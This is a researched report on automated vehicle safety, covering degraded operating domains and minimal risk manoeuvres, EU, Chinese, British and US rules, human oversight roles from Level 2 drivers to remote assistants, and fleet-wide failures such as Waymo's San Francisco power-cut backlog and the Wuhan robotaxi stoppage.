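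Koopman, Osyk and Weast later extended the idea by proposing "µ-ODDs". According to Kröger and Brettin, these cover infrequent situations with more limited capabilities, such as slower driving in freezing conditions. A vehicle could use one when the weather changes, even if nothing on it has failed. Ferreira and Fallahi cite a 2022 study in which a vehicle that had lost some of its sensors found its position by other means, and a 2024 study that linked ODD monitoring to degraded driving. Another 2024 study found that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety. Ferreira and Fallahi themselves choose the backup hardware and the response to each fault together.

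### What European and Chinese rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, including trucks that run between fixed hubs. The system must anticipate exits from its ODD and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary or when a failure prevents it from driving. For less serious faults, the Commission requires only a safe response, and its definition of a control strategy includes temporary speed restrictions. A restricted domain therefore seems compatible with the regulation as long as the truck stays within its approved ODD.

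During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, although it may brake harder after a severe failure. It must stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. That wording works for both a bus and a truck, but the maker and the approval authority still have to agree on what is safest on each stretch of road.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system performs the manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and it must be able to change lanes while doing so. It must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop within its lane. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on the severity of the failure. Both the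 European and Chinese rules require a warning to other road users, such as hazard lights. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that the Chinese standard does not cover automated parking.

The rules on restarting differ more. In the EU, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. In China, a Level 3 system can become active again only after someone restarts the powertrain. Restarting the powertrain is a deliberate act, but it doesn't confirm that the cause, such as rain or a faulty sensor, is gone.

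The EU also allows an operator to ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. This is useful for clearing a lane but too slow for reaching a distant exit. At 6 km/h, the truck could reach a lay-by 30 metres ahead in 18 seconds, but an exit a kilometre away would take 10 minutes.

Kröger and Brettin point out that the regulation gives no procedure for a vehicle whose fault remains or for partial faults, such as the loss of a backup power supply. They also note that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes driving, while the vehicle's own checks appear to be enough under the EU text.

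Restarting can be dangerous even after the cause of the stop has gone. A loaded truck that accelerates at 0.4 metres per second squared needs 56 seconds and more than 600 metres to reach 80 km/h. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may decide to leave a working vehicle on the shoulder because rejoining fast traffic would be riskier. Whoever makes these decisions needs suitable training and information.

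### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The car drove into the standing water instead of taking another route, according to The Next Web (2026), but nobody was hurt.

On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems (recall 26E026), which on faster roads might slow down for such a flood but not stop.

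Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but a car often cannot tell how deep the water is. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 49 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If it has not confirmed that the water is shallow by the time it is that far away, it should start braking to a halt. Waymo's software may have avoided stopping because a stationary car is more dangerous on a faster road. That would be consistent with the defect being limited to faster roads, but the company did not give this reason.

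On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a fast road was likely to flood. It also suspended service in San Antonio. When TTNews published *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026), Waymo's cars were driving themselves there again but not yet carrying passengers.

These limits make a car less likely to meet a flood, but they don't change what it does if it meets one. A blocked drain can still flood a road that the map shows as low-risk. Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, described the final remedy as still under development and told the company to file an amended report explaining it.

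## Assigning human oversight

After the depot truck stops on the shoulder, someone has to decide whether it may set off again. Other people supervise driver assistance from behind the wheel, take over from Level 3 systems, or stop machines in a yard. A maker whose safety case relies on any of these people has to show that the person would notice a problem early enough to act.

### Five roles compared

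| Role | What the person sees | What the person decides | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising assistance (Level 2) | The road, when looking at it | Every correction, and whether the road suits the system | Often 1 to 4 seconds |
| Fallback user (Level 3) | Perhaps a film, until the system asks for help | How to drive on after the request | About 5 to 15 seconds |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and the vehicle's question | Which answer, permission or route to give | As long as the vehicle can safely wait |
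| Remote driver | Camera images that arrive late | All steering and braking | Often 1 to 4 seconds, minus the delay |
| Site supervisor | Maps, alarms and some cameras | Whether to stop, restart or reroute machines | From several seconds to hours |

Under SAE International's definitions, a remote assistant supplies information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Both work at screens, possibly in the same room. A truck waits if an assistant takes 20 seconds to answer, but it may crash if a remote driver looks away for that long.

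A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds two kinds of remote support. Remote termination disables an automated feature until someone lifts the ban, and remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them.

### Drivers who supervise assistance

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial control systems automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but then ask people to monitor the automation and handle whatever the designers could not automate. She noted that even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they seldom use, so automation that works better leaves them less prepared when it fails.

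Recent car crashes fit her description. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes and makes recommendations, but cannot impose rules. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise at 74.7 mph hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed that car's driver. In the 5 seconds before the crash, while the Ford covered about 167 metres, the Ford's driver looked at the infotainment screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. Between and after those glances, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His glances at the road were too short for him to notice the stationary car, but each one reset the timer that would have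 triggered a distraction warning.

He had already received two warnings in the previous half-minute, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects a monitor to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and to reset only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. A monitor that met those criteria should have detected this pattern.

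Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise drove at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit and hit two stationary cars, killing both drivers. The monitor recorded the Ford's driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. Investigators suspected she was looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel, so they tested that position in a similar car. In every test, the monitor classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. According to the NTSB, she was also impaired by alcohol.

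Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In both cases the vehicle ahead had just swerved round the obstacle, so an attentive driver had some chance of avoiding it, although the vehicle that swerved in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at motorway speed at night. The drivers were therefore the only protection against this hazard. The system usually worked well, which had encouraged them to stop watching, so engineers should not treat a system and its supervisor as independent safeguards.

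Crash investigations cannot show how often supervision works. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) instead collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at junctions, they had 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another vehicle.

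In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, then fell below its earlier minimum in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and that a quarter lasted more than 5 seconds.

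A falling time to collision does not mean that the driver has failed. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes at this rate:

−1 + *s* × *b* / *c*²

If a car is 45 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. The driver can avoid a crash by braking 2.5 metres per second squared harder than the vehicle ahead, but the time to collision will keep falling at first unless that difference is more than 5 metres per second squared. Designers therefore have to leave enough margin for the driver's braking to build up, and automatic emergency braking should stay ready after the handover.

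Supervising drivers can also respond to hazards that the car may not have detected properly. Wang and Zhou reviewed recordings of 749 safety-critical takeovers, of which 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals.

However, every clip contains a takeover, so the dataset has no examples of drivers who never reacted. Its recordings come from cars equipped with openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which either controlled the car or recorded data while the factory system did. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

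### Assistance outside its intended roads

A Level 2 driver also has to decide whether the road is within the system's ODD. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot system on a divided road with occasional junctions. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but its software allowed them to, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). The NTSB recommended that all carmakers make such systems unavailable on unsuitable roads.

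NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar, later crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway, and a Tesla using Autopilot hit its trailer at 69 mph without braking, killing the car's driver. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the 5 miles of road around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways, along with 17 places to cross the median.

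The car driver had switched on the steering function only 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel during the last 7.7 seconds. Long, boring supervision cannot explain a lapse that came so soon. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It also found that Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for contributed to the crash.

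An attentive driver might still have hit the truck, which began to cross less than 4 seconds before the impact. If the driver had noticed it 3.5 seconds before the impact, taken 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have reached the truck's path at about 52 km/h instead of 111 km/h.

The NTSB also listed the assessment of ODD-related risks among the safety issues in its investigation of a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, where the driver had been playing a game on his phone. Drivers have to remember a warning in a manual and apply it on every road, but a car with a map and satellite positioning can block activation of the system on the wrong type of road. Since drivers are poor at enforcing an ODD, makers should build in at least the limits that the car can check against a map.

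### Fallback users

A Level 3 system lets the driver stop watching but requests a takeover when it nears a limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the limit.

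In a 2019 meta-analysis, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, so results from driving simulators may not transfer directly to roads. Takeover time also depends on the situation. In one experiment, young drivers without a distracting task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

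The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. If 1% of fallback users need more than 10 seconds and a fleet makes 100,000 takeover requests a year, 10 seconds will be too short for about 1,000 of them. The vehicle therefore needs its own way to reach a minimal risk condition, even with a person in the driver's seat.

Researchers have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. From ten of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of another 6 seconds, which gives the driver time to understand the situation and complete a manoeuvre. The average buffer partly reflects the budgets researchers chose to test, since five of the ten studies compared only two budgets and recommended the longer one. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request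 for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a suitable buffer, but no one has established how large the buffer should be in each situation.

At 29 metres per second, the speed used earlier for the car approaching a motorway closure, a car travels 251 metres in 8.65 seconds. The car that stopped itself had to recognise the closure from about 270 metres away. A fallback user therefore does little to reduce the sensor range a car needs.

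A driver can respond quickly and still take over badly. Studies cited in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who knew more about their surroundings did not reliably take over faster or better, especially in complex situations. Mental stress before the takeover made their performance worse. Showing drivers a map of nearby traffic may therefore help less than reducing what they have to deal with during the takeover.

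In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to the new UN rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments would require a car to suspend any film or game it was providing as soon as the handover began. The car would check that the user was in a position to drive, was looking at relevant areas and had responded appropriately, then gradually reduce its own control. If too little time remained, it would stop safely instead of handing over to an unprepared person.

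### Remote assistants and site supervisors

Researchers have studied drivers far more than people in control rooms, so the case for remote assistance depends mostly on how much time the task allows. Suppose the depot truck stops before unsurveyed roadworks and requests permission to follow the cones. If an assistant takes 30 seconds to study the images and answer, the delay does little harm as long as the truck has stopped somewhere safe. If the truck were still moving at 80 km/h, it would travel 667 metres in that time.

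Remote assistance also depends on the vehicle recognising that it needs help. When a Waymo car did not recognise that a freeway lane was closed, there was nothing to trigger a request for help. Remote assistants can help when the vehicle is uncertain, for example about whether a worker's gesture means "go", but they could catch something it has missed only by watching continuously, which presents the same difficulty that Bainbridge described.

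Assistants also join in the middle of an event, so they may not know that a worker walked behind the truck 10 seconds earlier. A dirty camera affects their view as well as the truck's. The maker can send them the last half-minute of video and keep the truck's obstacle detection active after they give permission. Even so, an assistant who usually approves what the truck proposes may start to approve it without checking.

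A site supervisor has information that the machines lack, such as that a contractor has arrived early or that frost is forecast. But if a supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice an alarm and press the stop button, a warehouse vehicle moving at 2 metres per second will travel 10 metres before it starts to brake, much too late to protect a picker who steps out just ahead. Supervisors are therefore better suited to keeping machines out of a dangerous area before anyone is close to a machine.

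### Why remote driving has its own domain

The depot truck's specification allows gaps of up to 10 seconds in its data connection, which is reasonable while the ADS is driving. With a remote driver, the truck would travel 83 metres with nobody in control during a 10-second gap at 30 km/h. Even a working connection adds delay. If images take 0.2 seconds to arrive and commands take 0.1 seconds to return, the truck travels an extra 6.7 metres at 80 km/h before it responds, but only 1.7 metres at 20 km/h.

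Developers have usually chosen where to allow remote driving by measuring the network. Some plan routes only through areas with good coverage and lower the speed where it is weaker. Brettin and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper on teleoperation, their term for both remote driving and remote assistance, argue that good coverage is not enough for safety. Their reasoning can be set out in six steps:

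1. The connection depends on masts and on how many other people are using the network. The vehicle's maker controls neither, and a second network link reduces failures without ruling them out.
2. When the connection fails, the remote driver can do nothing, so the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.
3. The ADS seems the obvious system for this. But if the remote driver took over because the vehicle had left the ADS's ODD, nobody designed the ADS to work in those conditions, and the maker cannot rely on it to stop safely there.
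4. If the vehicle is still within that ODD, the ADS can stop it safely but could also have carried on driving, so remote driving is largely unnecessary.
5. Simpler fallbacks are inadequate. Braking in a straight line can cause a rear-end crash, and Level 2 assistance needs a supervisor, who has just lost contact.
6. The maker should therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection, if necessary using a separate system built only for that purpose.

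In symbols, let *M* be the set of conditions in which the vehicle can carry out that manoeuvre unaided, and *R* the ODD for remote operation. The rule is:

*R* ⊆ *M*

*R* can extend beyond the ODD of the ADS, because finding a safe place to stop may be possible in conditions where driving a whole route is not. In the paper's example, both systems can use a highway at 80 km/h in dry weather, only the remote driver can use it in rain, and neither can use it in snow. The authorities might therefore allow the service in summer but not in winter. If it snowed unexpectedly in summer, the vehicle would stop as the snow began.

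The argument matters because rare failures add up. Suppose the connection fails once in every 1,000 kilometres of remote driving. If 50 trucks each cover 20 kilometres a day that way, the fleet will average one failure a day. A reliable manoeuvre limits each failure to a delay when it could otherwise end in a crash.

Brettin and colleagues apply the rule to remote assistance too, because an ADS that follows advice outside its ODD has the same problem when the connection fails. Under their proposal, the safety case no longer depends on a perfect connection, though network quality still matters because a service that stops every few minutes is useless. They accept that emergencies, such as rescuing people from a disaster, might justify remote driving outside the ODD.

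The hardest part is building the system that performs the manoeuvre. In roadworks at night, it has to detect workers, cones and following traffic, which the ADS may have been unable to do. The paper concedes that a vehicle with this capability is in effect a Level 4 vehicle, although developers often present remote driving as a way to avoid that difficulty. The proposal also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which makes the manoeuvre a function of the ADS, not of a separate system. The paper's argument is conceptual, without tests, and one of its authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars.

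Low speed makes the proposal more practical. At 20 km/h, a truck that takes half a second to detect a lost connection and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres. Stopping in place is usually acceptable in a yard, so the maker can allow remote driving almost everywhere there. On the dual carriageway, the truck might have to find a gap and reach the shoulder before stopping.

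### Legal duties on public roads

The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles define a "remote intervention operator", who may request a minimal risk manoeuvre or a change of route, and may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary. The operator may not drive the vehicle. If the depot truck stopped before roadworks, the operator could approve a path past the cones but could not steer along it. The rules also require vehicles with both a manual and a driverless mode to be stationary when they change mode, which avoids the takeover problem.

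Germany's road traffic law has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly but must be able to approve manoeuvres it proposes and to deactivate it. The vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk state when it reaches the limits of its operating area. Brettin and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether a vehicle may instead continue past those limits with remote help. A separate German regulation has allowed remotely driven vehicles since December 2025. Applicants must describe the intended area, network coverage, weather and traffic. The vehicle must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the regulation does not specify how.

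Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A maker therefore cannot get a system authorised as self-driving if it relies on an alert person to correct its mistakes. A "user-in-charge" in the vehicle is not liable for how it drives while the system is engaged, but must take over after a valid request. Vehicles without such a user need a licensed operator to oversee them. The Act still depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

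The United States has no binding federal rules for remote assistants. NHTSA's planned update of its voluntary guidance may include a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the agency is taking comments on the proposed topics until 31 July 2027. The country also has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, although NTSB called for stronger standards after the BlueCruise crashes. The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

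California's rules are stricter than the federal ones. A company that runs driverless cars must have a communication link between each car and a remote operator, and must monitor the state of that link. Since July 2026, the state law AB 1777 has also required companies to provide an emergency telephone line and equipment in each car that lets nearby police and firefighters speak to a remote operator.

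### Legal duties on industrial sites

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machinery such as driverless forklifts. Each machine must have a supervisory function that informs a remote supervisor of its movements and warns them of dangerous situations. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

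The regulation defines this supervision as remote and non-permanent, so the machine must protect people by itself between alerts. A supervisor may watch several machines, as long as they do not all need help at once. The duty applies to the machine's design, so the site operator must still make sure someone qualified is on shift and responds to alerts.

The EU AI Act's broader duty of human oversight requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. This duty does not apply directly to road vehicles that need EU type-approval, but the Commission must take it into account when writing future vehicle rules.

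Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies to some machinery. A learned system that detects people in front of a forklift is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and an outside body has to assess it. The original start date for such products was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, and later negotiations also covered whether machinery should be subject to the Machinery Regulation alone. Makers should check the amended Act before planning around either date.

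### Matching the role to the time available

People are most reliable when the vehicle has already stopped, the question is clear and the answer can wait. They can also provide information from outside the vehicle, such as a phoned report of a burst water main. Supervising drivers sometimes catch hazards that the sensors miss, but a safety case should not rely on them to catch a rare one, especially when the system has worked well for months.

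In the table, the times are approximate, and every row assumes that the person is alert and has the necessary information.

| Time to harm | Example | Role that can still help | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | A picker steps out just ahead of a forklift | None | Barriers, low speed and automatic braking |
| 1 to 5 seconds | A stationary car appears ahead | A driver who is already watching, or a remote driver at low speed | Automatic braking, and a safe stop if the remote connection fails |
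| 5 to 15 seconds | A motorway feature approaches the end of its ODD | A fallback user | An early request, and a minimal risk manoeuvre if nobody responds |
| 15 seconds to several minutes | A truck has stopped before unexpected roadworks | A remote assistant, or a site supervisor in a yard | A safe place to wait, and a vehicle that recognises its own doubt |
| Several minutes to hours | Ice is forming or a storm is approaching | A site supervisor or dispatcher | Reliable measurements, and the authority to stop work |

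## Preparing for events that affect a whole fleet

A remote assistant who takes 30 seconds to help one stopped truck needs 20 minutes to help 40. An operator may have good evidence that each vehicle is safe on its own and still not know what will happen when many need help at once.

### Why failures arrive together

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several things that designers expected to fail separately. Driverless fleets are prone to these failures because their vehicles run the same software. Some human drivers will misjudge a flooded street and others won't, but cars with identical software will probably all respond the same way. The vehicles also share remote staff, mobile networks, charging depots and roads.

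Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any moment, so 0.8 cars are stuck on average. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at a given moment is about 1 in 70 million. One event a year that strands 400 cars for an hour would raise the average only to about 0.85. An operator who tracks the average would hardly notice the change, even though the stranded cars may block a city's junctions for that hour.

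### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

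Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began to recall cars because its own sites had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told cars to park or return to their depots.

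Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes ordinary waits in traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently because they confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

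*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking the road, so some trouble occurred well before 5 pm.

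Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending service stops new trips, but cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark junctions.

### An operational failure

Experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo instead blamed the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman had reached a similar conclusion within days, telling Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems.

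The timeline largely supports him. The cars could cross dark junctions, and the suspension came nearly an hour after requests surged. But a few cars in a large fleet get stuck on any normal day, so an "as soon as" rule has to specify how many stuck cars trigger a suspension.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also suspects that developers have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

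Smith also argues that Level 3 may describe a car better than Level 4 if the car waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. Where the car stops matters more to an ambulance crew than the label, but a maker who claims Level 4 should be able to show that waiting for help is safe.

The cars could handle dark traffic signals. However, an ODD written for one car has no attribute for the number of other cars waiting for the same staff, so each car can be inside its ODD while the service as a whole is beyond its limits. An operator needs separate limits for the fleet, such as a maximum wait for an assistant.

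Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFCTA reports that the company has introduced a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training.

These changes should help in another power cut. But an earthquake or flood would produce different requests, which an alert for dark signals might not count. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. It also wants the location and duration of each stop, which Waymo treats as confidential. The city has the better argument on data, because a total of 1,593 stops doesn't distinguish two-minute waits in traffic from cars that blocked an ambulance.

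### Working the queue

Suppose 12 assistants can each clear 120 requests an hour, or 1,440 in total. If each of 800 vehicles makes one request an hour, the assistants are busy 56% of the time and answer most requests at once. If a power cut raises the rate to five requests per vehicle each hour, 4,000 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 2,560 an hour.

It cannot keep growing at that rate, because a waiting vehicle doesn't make further requests. Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *r* the requests that each makes per hour of driving, and *C* the number the staff can clear in an hour. If *N* × *r* is greater than *C*, the queue settles when the vehicles still driving make exactly *C* requests an hour. The number left waiting is then:

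*N* − *C*/*r* = 800 − 1,440/5 = 512

Nearly two thirds of the fleet would be standing still, and each vehicle would wait about 21 minutes for an answer. The queue would build quickly, with about 290 vehicles waiting after ten minutes.

| Change | Vehicles waiting | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 21 minutes |
| Double the staff to 24 | 224 | 5 minutes |
| Halve the fleet to 400 | 112 | 5 minutes |
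| Cut requests from 5 to 2 an hour | 80 | 3 minutes |
| Halve the fleet and cut requests to 2 an hour | About 7, all being answered | About 30 seconds |

The operator would need 34 assistants to keep up with 4,000 requests an hour, and 60 to bring the share of time they spend on requests back down to 56%. Few companies could find 48 more trained people within ten minutes. Cutting the number of requests is faster than adding staff if the software can do it for every vehicle at once, as Waymo's blackout marker is meant to. But if the assistants' confirmations were preventing mistakes, removing them could lead to fewer blocked junctions but more collisions. Before the maker relies on cutting requests, it needs evidence that the cars can safely cross junctions without help when the traffic lights are out.

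With 12 assistants and 800 vehicles, the queue begins to build at 1.8 requests per vehicle an hour. Below that rate the service looks healthy, so a fleet could run for years at one request per vehicle an hour without its operators learning that a queue would build at two.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Suppose five robotaxis are lined up at a dark traffic signal and the front car's request is behind 290 others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, all five cars wait 12 minutes. If staff answer the front car first and apply what they learn about the junction to the cars behind it, they can free all five with one decision.

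### Pausing before or after vehicles get stuck

On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped at about 10:20 am in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

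After that spring's flooded-road recall, stopping was the right choice for a single car, but on Oak Street it made the road worse for everyone else.

Waymo told riders through its app shortly after 11 am that it had paused service across the Bay Area, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before the pause. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) mentions another disabled car, on Bayshore Boulevard, and says the pause was still in effect at 3 pm. Reducing the fleet beforehand probably limited the number of stuck cars, but the full pause came at least 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street.

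ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo announced its next pause on Sunday 22 November. Service would stop at 4 am the next day because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. City officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing before the storm gave riders time to make other plans and kept cars in depots, where they couldn't block flooded streets.

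Waymo had used both approaches before. It paused service in San Francisco on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026 it paused service in Atlanta after a flood incident, and in Dallas and Houston before forecast storms, according to Quartz (2026).

An operator that pauses early gives up trips that its vehicles could have made safely. If, for illustration, a day's pause cost the operator $300,000 and a storm that caught the fleet on the streets cost it $2 million, the operator would save money on average by pausing when the chance of such a storm exceeded 15%. Leaving the decision to the operator is a problem because the city bears the harm when the fleet delays an ambulance, so an operator that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

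A pause also takes transport away from people who may need it. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that accounts for mass dependence on automated vehicles. If many residents had no car, a pause just before an evacuation could strand them. Earthquakes and substation fires can't be forecast a day ahead, so an operator also needs a way to shrink the service within minutes.

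### Stoppages in Wuhan and in logistics

On the evening of 31 March 2026, over 100 robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service froze at the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers spent up to two hours in them (Gioino, 2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries (DZRH News, 2026). Wang (2026) mentions videos showing that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

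A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform. That would explain why so many stopped at once, and customer service told one passenger that there was a network fault. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

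A fallback can itself be the common cause of a fleet-wide failure. One car that stops in its lane after losing its connection creates a local hazard, but a hundred cars doing so on a city's main roads block the routes that police and recovery crews need to reach them. A safety case for a minimal risk manoeuvre should therefore cover what happens if the whole fleet performs it at once.

China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the incident (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In August, Apollo Go returned to some suburban districts of Wuhan but not to the busy centre. The June draft of China's mandatory standard requires a vehicle to cope using its own onboard system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

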